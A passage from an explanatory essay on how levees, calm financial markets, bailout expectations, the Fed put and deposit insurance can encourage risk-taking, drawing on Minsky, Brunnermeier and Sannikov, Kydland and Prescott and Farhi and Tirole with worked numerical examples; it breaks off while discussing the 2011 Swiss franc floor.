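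Of these studies, 42.9% measured only exposure, so the support is less overwhelming than it looks. Among those published in 2024 and 2025, the share was 68.8%. Fusinato and colleagues argue that evidence of exposure isn't conclusive, because people behind a levee may prepare well, and people in a place that isn't growing may still have a false sense of safety.

The break-even calculation gives another reason for caution. Researchers could count a doubling of exposure behind a levee as confirmation of the levee effect even where the levee had cut expected losses by a quarter. They are also more likely to study the effect in places where they suspect it, so 69.6% is a poor estimate of the share of levees that cause it.

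There is fairly strong evidence that levees have encouraged building and that the floods they fail to stop can do more damage as a result. The evidence on whether levees usually raise total losses is much weaker. In the Sny Island study, one of the few to compare losses with and without levees, total losses were lower with levees.

### The value of building on protected land

An economist could reply that a rise in total flood losses is no reason to regret a levee. People build on floodplains because the land is flat, fertile or close to a port, and a levee lets more of them use it. In the example, the yearly loss returns to 0.8 when there are 2.67 times as many buildings, so the expected loss for each building is still 63% lower than it was before the levee.

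Each addition as large as the original town adds 0.3 a year to expected flood losses. If building there is worth at least 0.3 a year more than building on the next-best site, the growth is worthwhile, even though an extreme flood will one day cost 80. WetTown with durable levees is an example, since it grew the most despite having the most destructive floods. The 3–4% rise in house prices that Bradt and Aldy found is also some evidence that buyers value the protection.

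This reply is partly right, and many accounts of the levee effect omit it. But it holds only if the people who decide to build know about the remaining risk and pay for it. House prices will overstate the benefit if buyers think the levee has removed the danger, or if they expect taxpayers to cover the damage. The buyers also don't compensate people in places like Hannibal, where the water goes instead.

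According to the UC Davis account, Pinter's rule of thumb is that a levee makes sense when the buildings it protects are concentrated, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento meets these conditions. Natomas, a nearby floodplain, did not because it was largely undeveloped, and developers put up billions of dollars' worth of buildings there once it had a levee. Requiring that the buildings already exist is probably too strict, since new homes have value too. Whether Natomas was a mistake depends on whether people would still have built there if they had had to pay for the levee and for damage from any flood it failed to stop.

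## Borrowing and risk-taking in calm financial markets

When borrowers and lenders feel safe, debt grows, which can make a crash both more likely and more expensive. Borrowers who can't pay have to sell what they own, and their sales lower prices for everyone else. Levees differ in that people who feel safe behind them build more houses, which makes a flood more expensive but not more likely.

### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

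Minsky sorted borrowers by how much of their debt payments they can cover from income. A hedge borrower can pay the interest and repay the loan on schedule. A speculative borrower can pay only the interest, so it has to keep replacing old loans with new ones. A Ponzi borrower can't pay the interest from income, so it has to borrow more or sell assets to cover it.

Suppose three firms each owe 100 and must repay 10 of it this year. Including interest, each must pay 15 if the interest rate is 5%, or 19 if it is 9%.

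| Firm's yearly income | Interest of 5 | Interest of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | hedge | speculative |
| 8 | speculative | Ponzi |
| 3 | Ponzi, 2 short of the interest | Ponzi, 6 short of the interest |

The rise in interest rates moves the first two firms down a category, although their incomes have not changed. It also makes the third firm insolvent sooner. If that firm has assets worth 110, refinances its repayments and borrows the interest its income does not cover, its debts exceed its assets in the fifth year at 5% and in the second year at 9%.

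In Minsky's theory, long prosperity gradually replaces hedge borrowers with speculative and Ponzi ones. If the authorities then tighten credit to fight inflation, many firms run short of cash at once and have to sell assets, and asset values can collapse. This can happen without an outside shock, and calm has the same effect whether or not suppression produced it.

Minsky called this shift a theorem, but his 1992 paper doesn't prove it and only partly explains it. Bankers make money by lending, so they keep inventing new ways to lend. In the simplest version of the theory, total profits equal total investment. Firms that borrow to invest therefore raise one another's profits and make one another's debts easier to repay, so the lending looks sound while the boom lasts.

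Other economists have filled the gaps in Minsky's theory in different ways, and Stockhammer (2025), in *Two types of Minsky cycles*, points out that there is no canonical Minsky model. Some versions are about business investment and others about house prices, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### How a capital rule turns calm into debt

Calm can increase borrowing even if nobody becomes more optimistic. A bank's capital is the funding that belongs to its owners and takes the first losses. Under the international Basel II rules, the capital a bank needed could depend on volatility, meaning how much asset prices had recently moved. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review of financial models, describes how banks under such a rule borrow more relative to their capital when markets are calm and less when prices fall.

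Suppose a bank's capital, as a share of its assets, must be at least five times measured volatility. When volatility is 2%, the bank needs capital of 10%, so its assets can be 10 times its capital. If volatility falls to 1%, it needs only 5%, and its leverage can rise to 20. A 6% fall in asset values would have cost the bank three-fifths of its capital at the lower leverage, but at the higher leverage it makes the bank insolvent.

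If assets really have become half as risky, a bank that follows this rule is as safe as before, because it would still take a loss of five times volatility to ruin it. But the bank measures volatility from the recent past, so it is in danger if volatility rises again before it has time to shrink.

The attempt to shrink makes things worse. Take two banks with capital of 10, one holding assets of 100 and the other 200, and let asset values fall by 1%. The first bank now has capital of 9, which supports assets of 90 at a leverage of 10, so it has to sell 9. The second has capital of 8 and has to sell 38 to get back to a leverage of 20. If the fall also pushes measured volatility back up to 2%, it has to sell 118, or about 60% of everything it owns. (This assumes that it can sell at the current price. Sales on that scale would push the price down and force further sales.)

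The same loop runs in reverse in good times, when banks' purchases raise prices and reduce volatility further. In simulations in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (2014), banks that followed this kind of rule produced repeated bubbles and crashes in stock prices without any outside cause. A low enough fixed limit on leverage reduced the swings. In a related model, *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015), changes in the capital buffer matter more than its average level, which suggests that much of the instability comes from letting the requirement fall when markets are calm.

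A fixed limit on borrowing does not account for how risky a bank's assets are, so a bank at the limit can still take more risk by swapping government bonds for risky loans.

Much of the borrowing also falls outside bank rules. In November 2025 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, warned of pockets of high leverage among hedge funds, while lenders were charging risky borrowers unusually little extra interest. Some of these funds trade on small price gaps between government bonds and related contracts, with assets of about 25 times their capital, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat to European bond market*. A 4% loss on those assets would use up all the capital. The funds hold offsetting positions, so a general fall in bond prices needn't ruin them, but a sudden widening of the gap could.

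### The volatility paradox

Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014), in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, showed that crises can persist in a very calm economy even if everyone understands the risks. In their model, experts have to borrow from households to buy capital goods, which the experts use more productively than households do.

In normal times, experts who suffer a loss pay themselves less and rebuild their net worth. After a run of losses, they can't cut their payouts any further, so they start selling assets to households, who will pay only a lower price. The lower price reduces every expert's net worth, and they have to sell more.

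The risk in this economy therefore has two parts. Basic risk comes from outside, as shocks to how productive capital is, and the forced sales add further risk on top. One would expect the added risk to disappear as basic risk falls towards zero, but it hardly changes:

| Basic risk | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most risk that forced sales add | 6.6% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Share of time when households hold some capital (crisis) | 14.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
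| Share of time when they hold more than half (deep crisis) | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

When the world becomes safer, experts pay themselves more and keep a smaller buffer against losses. Added risk persists because a smaller loss is enough to start the selling.

This result supports a weaker claim than the slogan writers often cite it for. In this example, a calm economy is no worse off than a turbulent one. When basic risk falls from 10% to 1%, the economy spends about three-quarters less time in crisis, and deep crises decline even more. The paradox is that reducing basic risk below 1% makes the economy almost no safer.

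Unlike Minsky's lenders, the experts in the model anticipate shocks rationally and never forget the last crisis. Each keeps a thin buffer because holding more capital is costly and most of the damage from its forced sales falls on others. Reminding people of past crises might help if lenders behave as Minsky describes, but it would have no effect in this model. Brunnermeier and Sannikov instead favour rules that make financial firms build up capital in good times and let them use it in bad ones.

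Another part of the paper describes something closer to fire or flood suppression. When experts can insure one another against losses that hit only one of them, individual failures stop and borrowing becomes cheaper. The experts then take on more leverage, which makes the whole system less stable. The insurance doesn't protect against shocks that hit everyone at once, which now matter most. Brunnermeier and Sannikov still think such insurance can leave people better off, provided it is combined with regulation.

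### Two centuries of volatility and banking crises

*Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) is the fullest test of whether calm comes before crises. It matches monthly stock returns for 60 countries, going back as far as 1800, with a list of 259 banking crises. The longest series covers 211 years, but the average country has only 62.

They calculated each year's volatility from twelve monthly inflation-adjusted returns. They then estimated a slow-moving volatility trend for each country, using only data available at the time. Their measure of low volatility is the number of percentage points by which volatility is below this trend, and the main test averages that gap over the previous five years.

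On average, each percentage point below trend raised the probability of a banking crisis starting in a given year by 1.01 percentage points. The typical country had a crisis start in about 2.9% of years, so this is roughly a one-third increase. The effect was smaller when Danielsson and colleagues averaged over one year (0.64 points) or ten (0.84). They suggest that people need a few quiet years to change their expectations, and that after long enough people stop regarding the quiet as unusual.

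The level of volatility did not predict crises once other conditions, such as inflation and government debt, were taken into account. One reason is that the same level can be low for one country and high for another. Average volatility was about 23% in emerging economies and 16% in developed ones, so 19% could mean a calm year or a turbulent one. Crises also seemed somewhat more likely after unusually high volatility, although that evidence was weak. If both low and high volatility are dangerous, a test that looks for a steady rise or fall in risk would miss the pattern. VoxEU's *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* argues that high volatility is also a poor warning because it tends to arrive once a crisis is under way.

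Danielsson and colleagues also looked at what happens between a calm period and a crisis. Credit tended to rise above its trend after long calm periods in 37 countries since the 1960s, and financial firms' leverage did the same in 31 countries since the 1980s. They estimate that a 1% fall in volatility below trend was associated with increases of 0.73% in excess credit and 0.63% in excess leverage. The evidence for the link with credit is stronger, because the leverage result uses only 118 observations.

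### Credit booms and fading memories

The last step, from credit to crisis, has strong independent support. The economists Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 79 major banking crises in 14 developed countries over about 140 years. When inflation-adjusted lending had grown about 7 percentage points a year faster than usual over five years, the yearly probability of a crisis was 2.8 percentage points higher than the usual level of just under 4%.

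Considering low volatility as well as credit seems to improve crisis prediction. A forecaster shown two years, only one of which began a crisis, would pick the right one 50% of the time by guessing. Schularick and Taylor's credit model was right 72% of the time in their own tests. On the same countries and crises, Danielsson and colleagues reached 80% with low volatility alone and 85% with both volatility and credit.

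None of this shows what people were thinking, which is central to Minsky's account. Ristolainen (2026), in *Quantifying Minsky Cycles*, tried to measure it by comparing economists' growth forecasts with those of a machine-learning model given the same public information. The paper counted forecasts as optimistic if they were rosier than that information justified. The forecast surveys begin only in 1991, so Ristolainen trained a second model to estimate optimism from *Wall Street Journal* headlines and extended the measure back to 1903, for 78 countries.

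In *When memories fade bad credit booms follow*, Ristolainen reports that optimism tended to grow with time since the last financial crisis, whatever the state of the economy. It was also higher where there were more young people relative to old people. Optimism did not predict faster growth in total credit, but more of the lending went to households and to industries such as construction and property, where earlier research had found that credit booms are more dangerous.

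This is probably the most direct evidence so far for Minsky's account of beliefs. It also corrects that account, because calm seems to change who gets loans more than how much people borrow overall. The older data deserve caution because they estimate the mood in dozens of countries from one American newspaper.

Optimism can also come from people reading too much into recent news. In *Real Credit Cycles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) built this tendency into a standard business cycle model and used the forecasting errors of managers at American companies to set the strength of the overreaction. The experts in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, by contrast, make no systematic errors.

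*Tackling the Volatility Paradox* (2025) measures how long one firm's losses keep raising risk in the rest of the financial system. An earlier version of the paper, which used data on firms in 50 countries over more than 30 years, found that this effect faded faster than usual before crises and during stock market booms, and lingered once a crisis had begun.

In Holling's terms, the system's engineering resilience was highest when its ecological resilience was running out. Some ecologists watch for slower recovery as a sign of an approaching threshold, but these markets recovered faster as they approached theirs.

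### How much the evidence can bear

The estimates depend somewhat on modelling choices. In Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer's (2016) draft of *Learning from History*, the effect was 1.12 points instead of 1.01, and unusually high volatility also predicted banking crises. In the final paper, the result for high volatility was no longer statistically significant. When they estimated the trend by another method, which some economists prefer, the effect of low volatility was still significant, but the coefficient was only about a tenth as large.

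The choice of period matters more. They found no significant link before 1914, when stock markets were small and most banks were partnerships. They also found none among 24 developed countries between 1967 and 2006, whichever of two lists of crises they used, though the link reappeared when they followed the same countries over the full period. They did find the link in the postwar decades, and it remained when they left out the world wars, the Great Depression, the 2008 crisis and several other waves of crises.

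The 259 crises are also not all independent, because crises spread across borders. Danielsson and colleagues therefore grouped them into 48 episodes and found that volatility averaged 0.53 percentage points below its trend over the five years before each episode, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

That average depends heavily on a few countries. Volatility was below trend before 27 of the 48 episodes and above it before the other 21, and a fair coin would do at least that well nearly a quarter of the time. The median episode followed volatility only about 0.1 points below trend. Without three crises in Argentina and one each in Peru, Indonesia and Mexico, the average would have been slightly above trend. It is a harsh test to remove only the most favourable cases. But Argentina and Peru had recently come out of hyperinflation, so their markets may have looked calm mainly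 by comparison with chaos. (Some of these countries also held their exchange rates steady, which brings in dangers of a different kind.)

Many calm periods end without a crisis. If a country's volatility stays 3 points below trend for five years, its yearly risk of a crisis rises from 2.9% to about 7%, according to the main estimate. Even then, there is about a 93% chance that no crisis begins in the following year. A government that tightened credit after every calm spell would mostly be responding to false alarms.

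The best counterexample is the period from 1945 to 1971, when stock markets were fairly calm yet banking crises almost disappeared from developed countries. Governments regulated banks tightly and restricted the movement of money across borders, and banks had plenty of liquid assets and little leverage. In an LSE summary of their earlier results, Danielsson and colleagues report that the link between volatility and crises weakened considerably in this period. Calm is probably much less dangerous when people can't easily respond to it by borrowing.

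A follower of Minsky could reply that the long calm eventually persuaded governments to remove those controls, and that crises then returned. This may be true, but the theory is very hard to refute if calm can take thirty years to cause a crisis.

### Easy credit as a common cause

Low interest rates, rather than calm itself, could explain much of the pattern. Cheap loans help weak firms survive and support asset prices, which keeps markets calm, but they also encourage debt. When rates rise, markets become volatile and borrowers default.

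Jiménez, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises*, give this explanation considerable support. They followed interest rates in 17 countries over 150 years and found that crises tended to come after about five years of cuts followed by three years of increases. After this pattern, a banking crisis began within three years in 18% of cases, about twice as often as usual. The figure was 36% if credit and asset prices had also boomed, but about 10%, close to normal, with only the boom or only the rate pattern.

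Central banks often raise rates because the economy is booming, so the boom might cause both the higher rates and the crisis. To reduce this problem, Jiménez and colleagues used rate changes that countries had in effect imported from abroad through their exchange rates. After five years of cuts, an increase of one percentage point over three years still raised the three-year probability of a crisis by 12 percentage points.

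Spanish loan records from 1995 to 2008 show that the riskier banks lent more to construction and property firms during long periods of falling rates. Defaults rose when rates went up again, especially on those loans. Minsky would have expected the firms in the table to fail in much the same way when interest went from 5% to 9%. The two explanations account for the crash similarly and differ mainly on whether calm markets or low interest rates produced the debts.

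Danielsson and colleagues allowed for interest rates in one of their checks, and the effect of low volatility became stronger. But they used the level of rates, and the findings of Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the path matters. Nobody seems to have tested low volatility against the whole sequence of cuts and increases, so cheap money could still be the main cause of the build-up of debt. If it is, making markets more turbulent would not prevent that build-up.

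Even if calm causes some of the borrowing, the borrowing has benefits. Using data for 73 countries since 1900, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer found in *The impact of risk cycles on business cycles* (2023) that economies grow faster at first when people perceive little risk. Growth later reverses, most sharply when the calm has lasted and credit has grown too much. Calm does more harm than good only if the later losses exceed the early gains.

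Like cheap money, a belief that governments will rescue failing banks could both calm markets and encourage borrowing, since it reassures investors and rewards the people who borrow most.

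## Bailouts and the expectation of rescue

A banker who expects a rescue can see the danger clearly and still take the risk. This moral hazard doesn't depend on a period of calm or on anyone thinking a crisis is unlikely. People who count on a bailout may remember the last crisis well, and remember that the government paid. Warnings about the danger would do little to restrain them, though they might restrain an over-optimistic lender.

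### Building where a levee will follow

The classic example is about floods. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagine a floodplain where it would be best for society if nobody built, but where flood protection is worth its cost once the houses are there. If people knew that the government would never protect them, they would stay away. But they know that it will build levees once enough of them have moved in, so they move in and the levees follow. In White's levee effect, by contrast, the levee comes first and attracts the houses. (The government that decides afresh each decade in Ouazad and Kahn's simulation has the problem that Kydland and Prescott describe.)

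At every point, the government in this example makes the best choice for the whole future, given where people already live. But people decided where to live by predicting that choice. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, it would be efficient to cancel the patent and let everyone use it, but few people would support a policy of doing so, because inventors would expect it and have less reason to invent.

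*Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria* (King, 2006) models the choice to live on a floodplain as a small game. Everyone on safe ground earns 100. Living on the floodplain is worth an extra 5, but floods cut income there to 60. A dam would stop the floods and cost every taxpayer 20, wherever they live.

| What each person ends up with | No dam | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Living on safe ground | 100 | 80 |
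| Living on the floodplain | 65 | 85 |

If nobody lives on the floodplain, the government builds nothing and everyone has 100. If everyone lives there, a dam raises each person from 65 to 85, so the government builds it. Anyone who expects the others to move there should move too, since they will pay for the dam either way. Both outcomes are stable, but everyone is 15 worse off in the one with the dam.

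A single resident would avoid this trap, knowing that their move would lead to the dam and the tax. The trap requires many people, each with too little influence to affect whether the dam is built. King points out that they would all vote to ban building on the floodplain before choosing where to live, but would all vote for the dam once they lived there.

### Why banks might choose to fail together

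Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, found a similar trap in banking. In their model, banks make long-term loans that need fresh money if a crisis comes. A bank can prepare by keeping cash, or it can rely on short-term debt and lend more from the start.

Take a bank with capital of 12 and a 30% chance of a crisis. In a crisis, it needs 1 of new money for each 1 of loans that it wants to keep going, but it can credibly promise to repay only 0.8. These numbers fit the model's assumptions and give the following results:

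- A careful bank lends 40 and has 8 in cash when the crisis comes. It borrows the other 32 and keeps all its loans going.
- A gambling bank lends 50 and has no spare cash. Lenders will cover only 80% of what it needs, however far it shrinks, so it loses all its loans.
- The central bank can save the gambling bank by cutting interest rates so far that lenders will hand over 1 now in return for 0.8 later.

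| Loans the bank sees through, on average | Other banks are careful, so no rescue | Other banks gamble, so there is a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Careful bank | 40 | 40 |
| Gambling bank | 35 | 50 |

Gambling alone is a mistake, but so is being careful while everyone else gambles. (A careful bank has some cash left over after a rescue, though not enough to make up the difference.)

The choices reinforce each other because each bank that gambles makes a rescue more likely for the rest. Low interest rates help every bank that needs to borrow, but they also lead to wasteful projects across the economy, and that damage is about the same whether few or many banks are in trouble. Suppose that saving a gambling bank is worth 5 more than the subsidy it takes from savers, and that low rates do 100 of other damage. A rescue is then worthwhile only if more than 20 banks have gambled.

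Banks also have an incentive to get into trouble at the same time. In standard finance theory, a firm should want to do well when the market does badly, but in this model a bank that fails alone gets no help. Large banks did take similar risks before 2008. Many had promised support to off-balance-sheet funds that were financed with very short-term debt. By January 2007, the debt of such funds equaled 77% of Citibank's equity and 201% of ABN Amro's. This fits the model, but bankers who had simply misjudged the risk would have behaved in much the same way.

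Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in the basic model, because a hundred small banks making the same bet would get the same rescue. It could help if a large bank's failure does more damage relative to its size. A rule that every bank must hold enough cash works better. If each bank holds 8 in cash for every 40 it lends, the central bank has no reason to cut rates in a crisis, and everyone knows it. The rule serves the same purpose as King's ban on building. However, banks may try to meet the requirement with assets that only look safe, and the more banks do this, the safer it is for others to copy them.

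Minsky was more concerned with what happens after a rescue. In *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (1986), he argued that government deficits and central bank lending had prevented another Great Depression, but that each rescue also validated the borrowing that had caused the crisis. Risky borrowers survived and their lenders got paid, so the next boom could start with more debt and greater risk-taking. In Farhi and Tirole's model, bankers don't need to learn from past rescues because they can work out in advance what the central bank will do.

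### What lenders to large banks expect

Most of the evidence on bailout expectations comes from bond and share prices. If lenders expect a rescue, they have little reason to charge a bank more when it takes more risk. In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) tested this with American bonds from 1990 to 2020. Until 2011, risk had less effect on the interest paid by the largest tenth of financial firms than on the interest paid by smaller ones. There was no such gap between large and small companies outside finance, so size alone doesn't explain it. The gap disappeared after 2012, once the Dodd-Frank Act had set up a procedure for closing large financial firms.

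Other researchers have estimated how likely investors think a rescue is. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) uses the accounts and security prices of six of the largest American banks. *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2026) compares the cost of insuring banks' debt with the risk of default implied by share options. If insurance becomes more expensive while default becomes less likely, lenders must expect to lose more in a default, which suggests they are less confident of a bailout. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020) instead uses share prices worldwide to estimate how much cheaper capital is for the most important banks than for other large ones.

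| Estimate | Before the 2008 crisis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bailout, Berndt and colleagues | about 95% | 80–90% |
| Chance of a bailout, Falasconi | about 94% | 75% after Dodd-Frank, later about 85% |
| Yearly funding advantage, Liberty Street Economics | 1.57% | 2.37% before the reforms, 1.37% after them |

Lenders lose money only when a failing bank is not bailed out, so a small fall in the chance of a bailout can greatly raise their expected losses. *Still too big to fail?* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that Berndt and colleagues still put the chance of a rescue at roughly 87% on average. If it was 95% before the crisis, the chance that lenders bear the loss has risen from 5% to 13%, which is 2.6 times as high. Berndt and colleagues found a similar rise in large banks' borrowing costs, which at a given risk of insolvency are about 170% higher than before,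 or 2.7 times as high.

The change in these probabilities is probably more reliable than their levels. Duffie (2020), *Still Too Big to Fail?*, reports an earlier version of the same research, which put the chance of a bailout at 65% before Lehman Brothers failed and about 20% afterwards. Those levels are very different from the later version's, but the chance of no bailout still rises by a factor of 2.3, from 35% to about 80%.

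The reforms may not explain the whole decline, because much else changed at the same time and the funding advantage did not fall in Asia. The advantage may also return when lenders next have reason to worry. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2014 that large banks had mostly lost their advantage in the bond market. But when it assumed that credit risk was as high as in 2008, the advantage returned in most of its models. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the reforms internationally, concluded in 2021 that they had reduced moral hazard, but its evidence was indirect because so few banks had gone through the new procedures. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, Hellwig (2021) disputed an earlier draft of the board's report, arguing that too-big-to-fail "is still with us".

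### Do protected banks take more risk?

Banks can use cheap borrowing to take more risk, but they don't have to. A bank that expects to survive a crisis also has more future profit to lose, which could make it more careful.

German banks provide some of the best evidence. In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter relied on the fact that regional politics affected which banks got help but not how risky they were. They found that a large rise in the expectation of a bailout (two standard deviations) increased a bank's probability of serious distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (2014), Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler studied the removal of guarantees. Germany agreed in 2001, after a legal dispute, to end state guarantees for its savings banks. Those banks then stopped lending to their riskiest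 borrowers, while banks that had never had the guarantee did not.

Falasconi's model suggests a moderate effect in the United States. Large banks' leverage ratio fell by about 3 percentage points after 2010. Lower bailout expectations account for about half of that fall, and tighter regulation accounts for most of the rest.

In *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (2011), however, Gropp and two other co-authors found no evidence across rich countries that guarantees made protected private banks riskier. The protected banks' competitors took more risk, apparently because the protected banks could borrow cheaply and this reduced the competitors' profits. A study that treats those competitors as an unaffected comparison group would miss this effect.

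Rescues can reduce total losses even if they encourage risk. In Dam and Koetter's example, distress becomes about 1.4 times as common, so a policy of rescue would raise total losses only if it saved less than about 30% of the cost of each case. This calculation leaves out the possibility that banks get into trouble together, which Farhi and Tirole worry about most and which is the hardest outcome to measure because it is so rare.

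### Rate cuts after stock-market falls

Stock investors may also expect help. Many believe in a "Fed put", named after an option that limits its owner's losses. A Richmond Fed account traces the idea to October 1987, when the Federal Reserve responded to a stock-market crash with easy money and lower interest rates.

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found in *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2020) that, from 1994 to 2008, a 10% fall in share prices between two Fed meetings predicted an interest rate cut of 0.32 percentage points at the next meeting and 1.27 points after a year. Rises in share prices did not predict matching rate increases, and the pattern did not appear before 1994.

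The Fed doesn't seem to have overreacted. Its officials mostly discussed falling share prices as something that would make households spend less, and they lowered their growth forecasts by about as much as private forecasters did. So each cut may have been sensible and still have led investors to expect the next one, as in Kydland and Prescott's floodplain example. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2021) report in the published version that policymakers knew the put could encourage risk-taking. The working paper found that this had little effect on their decisions, but it found only limited evidence that investors had borrowed more as a result.

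The put also has limits. In May 2022, with inflation above 8%, the Fed raised rates by half a point even though share prices had been falling for months. Noahpinion pointed out that this was the opposite of what investors had learned to expect.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

In March 2023, American authorities rescued the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, which few people had thought too big to fail. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, leaving about 94% of the bank's deposits uninsured. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed the next morning. Two days later, the authorities promised to pay every depositor in full, both at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York. They did not protect shareholders, and they imposed a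 special charge on other banks to cover the cost of protecting uninsured deposits.

The Fed also offered all banks loans against their bonds at face value, even though the bonds' market value had fallen. American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on bonds and similar securities at the end of 2022, so many of them had made the same bet. Offering them all help looks a lot like Farhi and Tirole's model. But the depositors can't have been confident of a rescue, or they would have had no reason to run. So the episode is better evidence that a rescue leads people to expect another than that such expectations caused this failure.

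Credit Suisse collapsed the same month. Since 2008, governments had prepared a procedure called bail-in, which turns part of a failing bank's debt into shares so that its creditors pay for the rescue. In 2020, Duffie had called it an open question whether governments would dare to use bail-in on a very large bank. The Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS, with public guarantees, instead of using bail-in. Holders of one risky class of bond lost about 16 billion francs, while ordinary bondholders lost nothing.

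Both failures were still prompting reform proposals in 2025. The Swiss government proposed that UBS hold about $26 billion more capital to back its foreign subsidiaries. In the United States, Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks proposed insuring up to $10 million in accounts that pay no interest, which businesses use for payroll. The Swiss plan would reduce the need for another rescue. The American plan would turn an expected rescue into a formal guarantee, though banks would pay for it in advance through insurance premiums.

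### When a backstop prevents the failure

A promise of rescue can also remove the danger. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank, which invests in projects that return 2 per unit if left to finish but only 1 if the bank ends them early. The bank lets anyone withdraw 1.1 at any time. If only the 25 people who need their money early withdraw, the bank pays out 27.5, and the other 75 later get about 1.93 each.

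If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank owes 110 but can raise only 100, so the last nine people in the queue get nothing. Anyone who expects a run therefore has reason to join it, even though the bank is sound. Insurance removes that reason, so nobody runs and the insurer never has to pay.

The United States had shown how much damage runs could do. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and Ben Bernanke argued in 1983 that this deepened the Depression because the surviving lenders could not easily tell which borrowers were sound. Federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and only nine banks failed that year. (The government had also closed many of the weakest banks in 1933, so insurance doesn't deserve all the credit.)

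The result assumes that the bank can't choose riskier projects, but real banks can. In the 1980s, many American savings and loan associations had lost most of their capital, so their owners had little left to lose. Some used insured deposits to gamble on property, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (2014), Deniz Anginer, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu found that banks in countries with generous insurance were riskier in the years before the 2008 crisis but safer during it, and that the increase in risk was the larger effect. Insurance is a strong counterexample to the slogan when the danger is a run on a sound bank, but a much weaker one when the danger is bad lending.

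### Why refusing to rescue is hard

Refusing to rescue one firm can lead to far larger rescues, as happened within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse. The investment bank filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, a large money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced losses, and the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. By the end of the week, the Treasury had offered to guarantee money market funds.

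A critic of bailouts could reply that Lehman's failure did so much harm because its creditors had expected to be safe, especially after the government helped to save Bear Stearns six months earlier. Acharya and colleagues give this some support, finding that large financial firms' borrowing costs fell more than small firms' after the Bear Stearns rescue and rose more after Lehman's collapse. But if the critic is right, it is also harder for a government to refuse the next rescue, because refusing does the most damage when creditors are counting on help.

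The standard compromise goes back to Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), which argued that in a panic the central bank should lend freely against good collateral, but at a high rate of interest. Sound banks survive, and the high rate discourages them from relying on the central bank in normal times. The rescue in Farhi and Tirole's model relies on very low rates, so it lacks this deterrent. The modern version of Bagehot's approach adds capital requirements to make insolvency less likely, and imposes losses on the owners and creditors of banks that become insolvent anyway.

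The rule requires officials to tell a sound bank from an insolvent one, often over a weekend. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have paid out in full if the bank could have held them long enough, but at market prices its losses on them had wiped out most or all of its capital. Closing a global bank is harder still. Liberty Street Economics notes that the most important banks have, on average, more than 1,000 subsidiaries in more than 40 jurisdictions, and that few authorities have signed agreements on how to jointly close a particular bank.

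American officials long tried to limit moral hazard by refusing to say whom they would save. This vagueness does little good if investors can work out what the government will want to do in a crisis. Capital and cash requirements work even if nobody believes a promise of no rescue, just as a ban on building would keep people off Kydland and Prescott's floodplain even if everyone expected the levee. But governments can also relax these rules. In November 2025, American regulators loosened a limit on the largest banks' leverage, partly so that the banks could hold more government bonds.

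## Suppressed volatility in currencies and politics

Governments sometimes promise to hold a price steady, much as they promise to rescue banks. When a price barely moves, its volatility may be suppressed or absent, and the two look the same on a chart. Volatility is suppressed if someone absorbs the pressure on the price, for example by buying whatever others want to sell, and absent if there is little pressure on it.

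If volatility is absent, the price without support would stay close to the actual price, and withdrawing the support would change little. If volatility is suppressed, the price that would prevail without support drifts while the actual price stays put, and the actual price jumps by the difference on the day the support ends.

Past values of *P* don't show the size of that gap, and they are weak evidence of how likely the support is to end. If a central bank has a one-in-five chance each year of ending its support, there is still a 47% chance that the support lasts at least three years and four months, which is how long the Swiss franc's limit lasted.

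### The Swiss franc floor

In 2011, fears about the euro led investors to buy francs, which made Swiss exports expensive and threatened the country with falling prices. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank (SNB) said it would no longer let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities" to prevent this.

A central bank that props up its own currency spends foreign reserves and can run out of them. The Swiss National Bank (SNB) was holding the franc down, so it could buy foreign currency with francs it created. But the more foreign currency it bought, the more it stood to lose if the franc rose.

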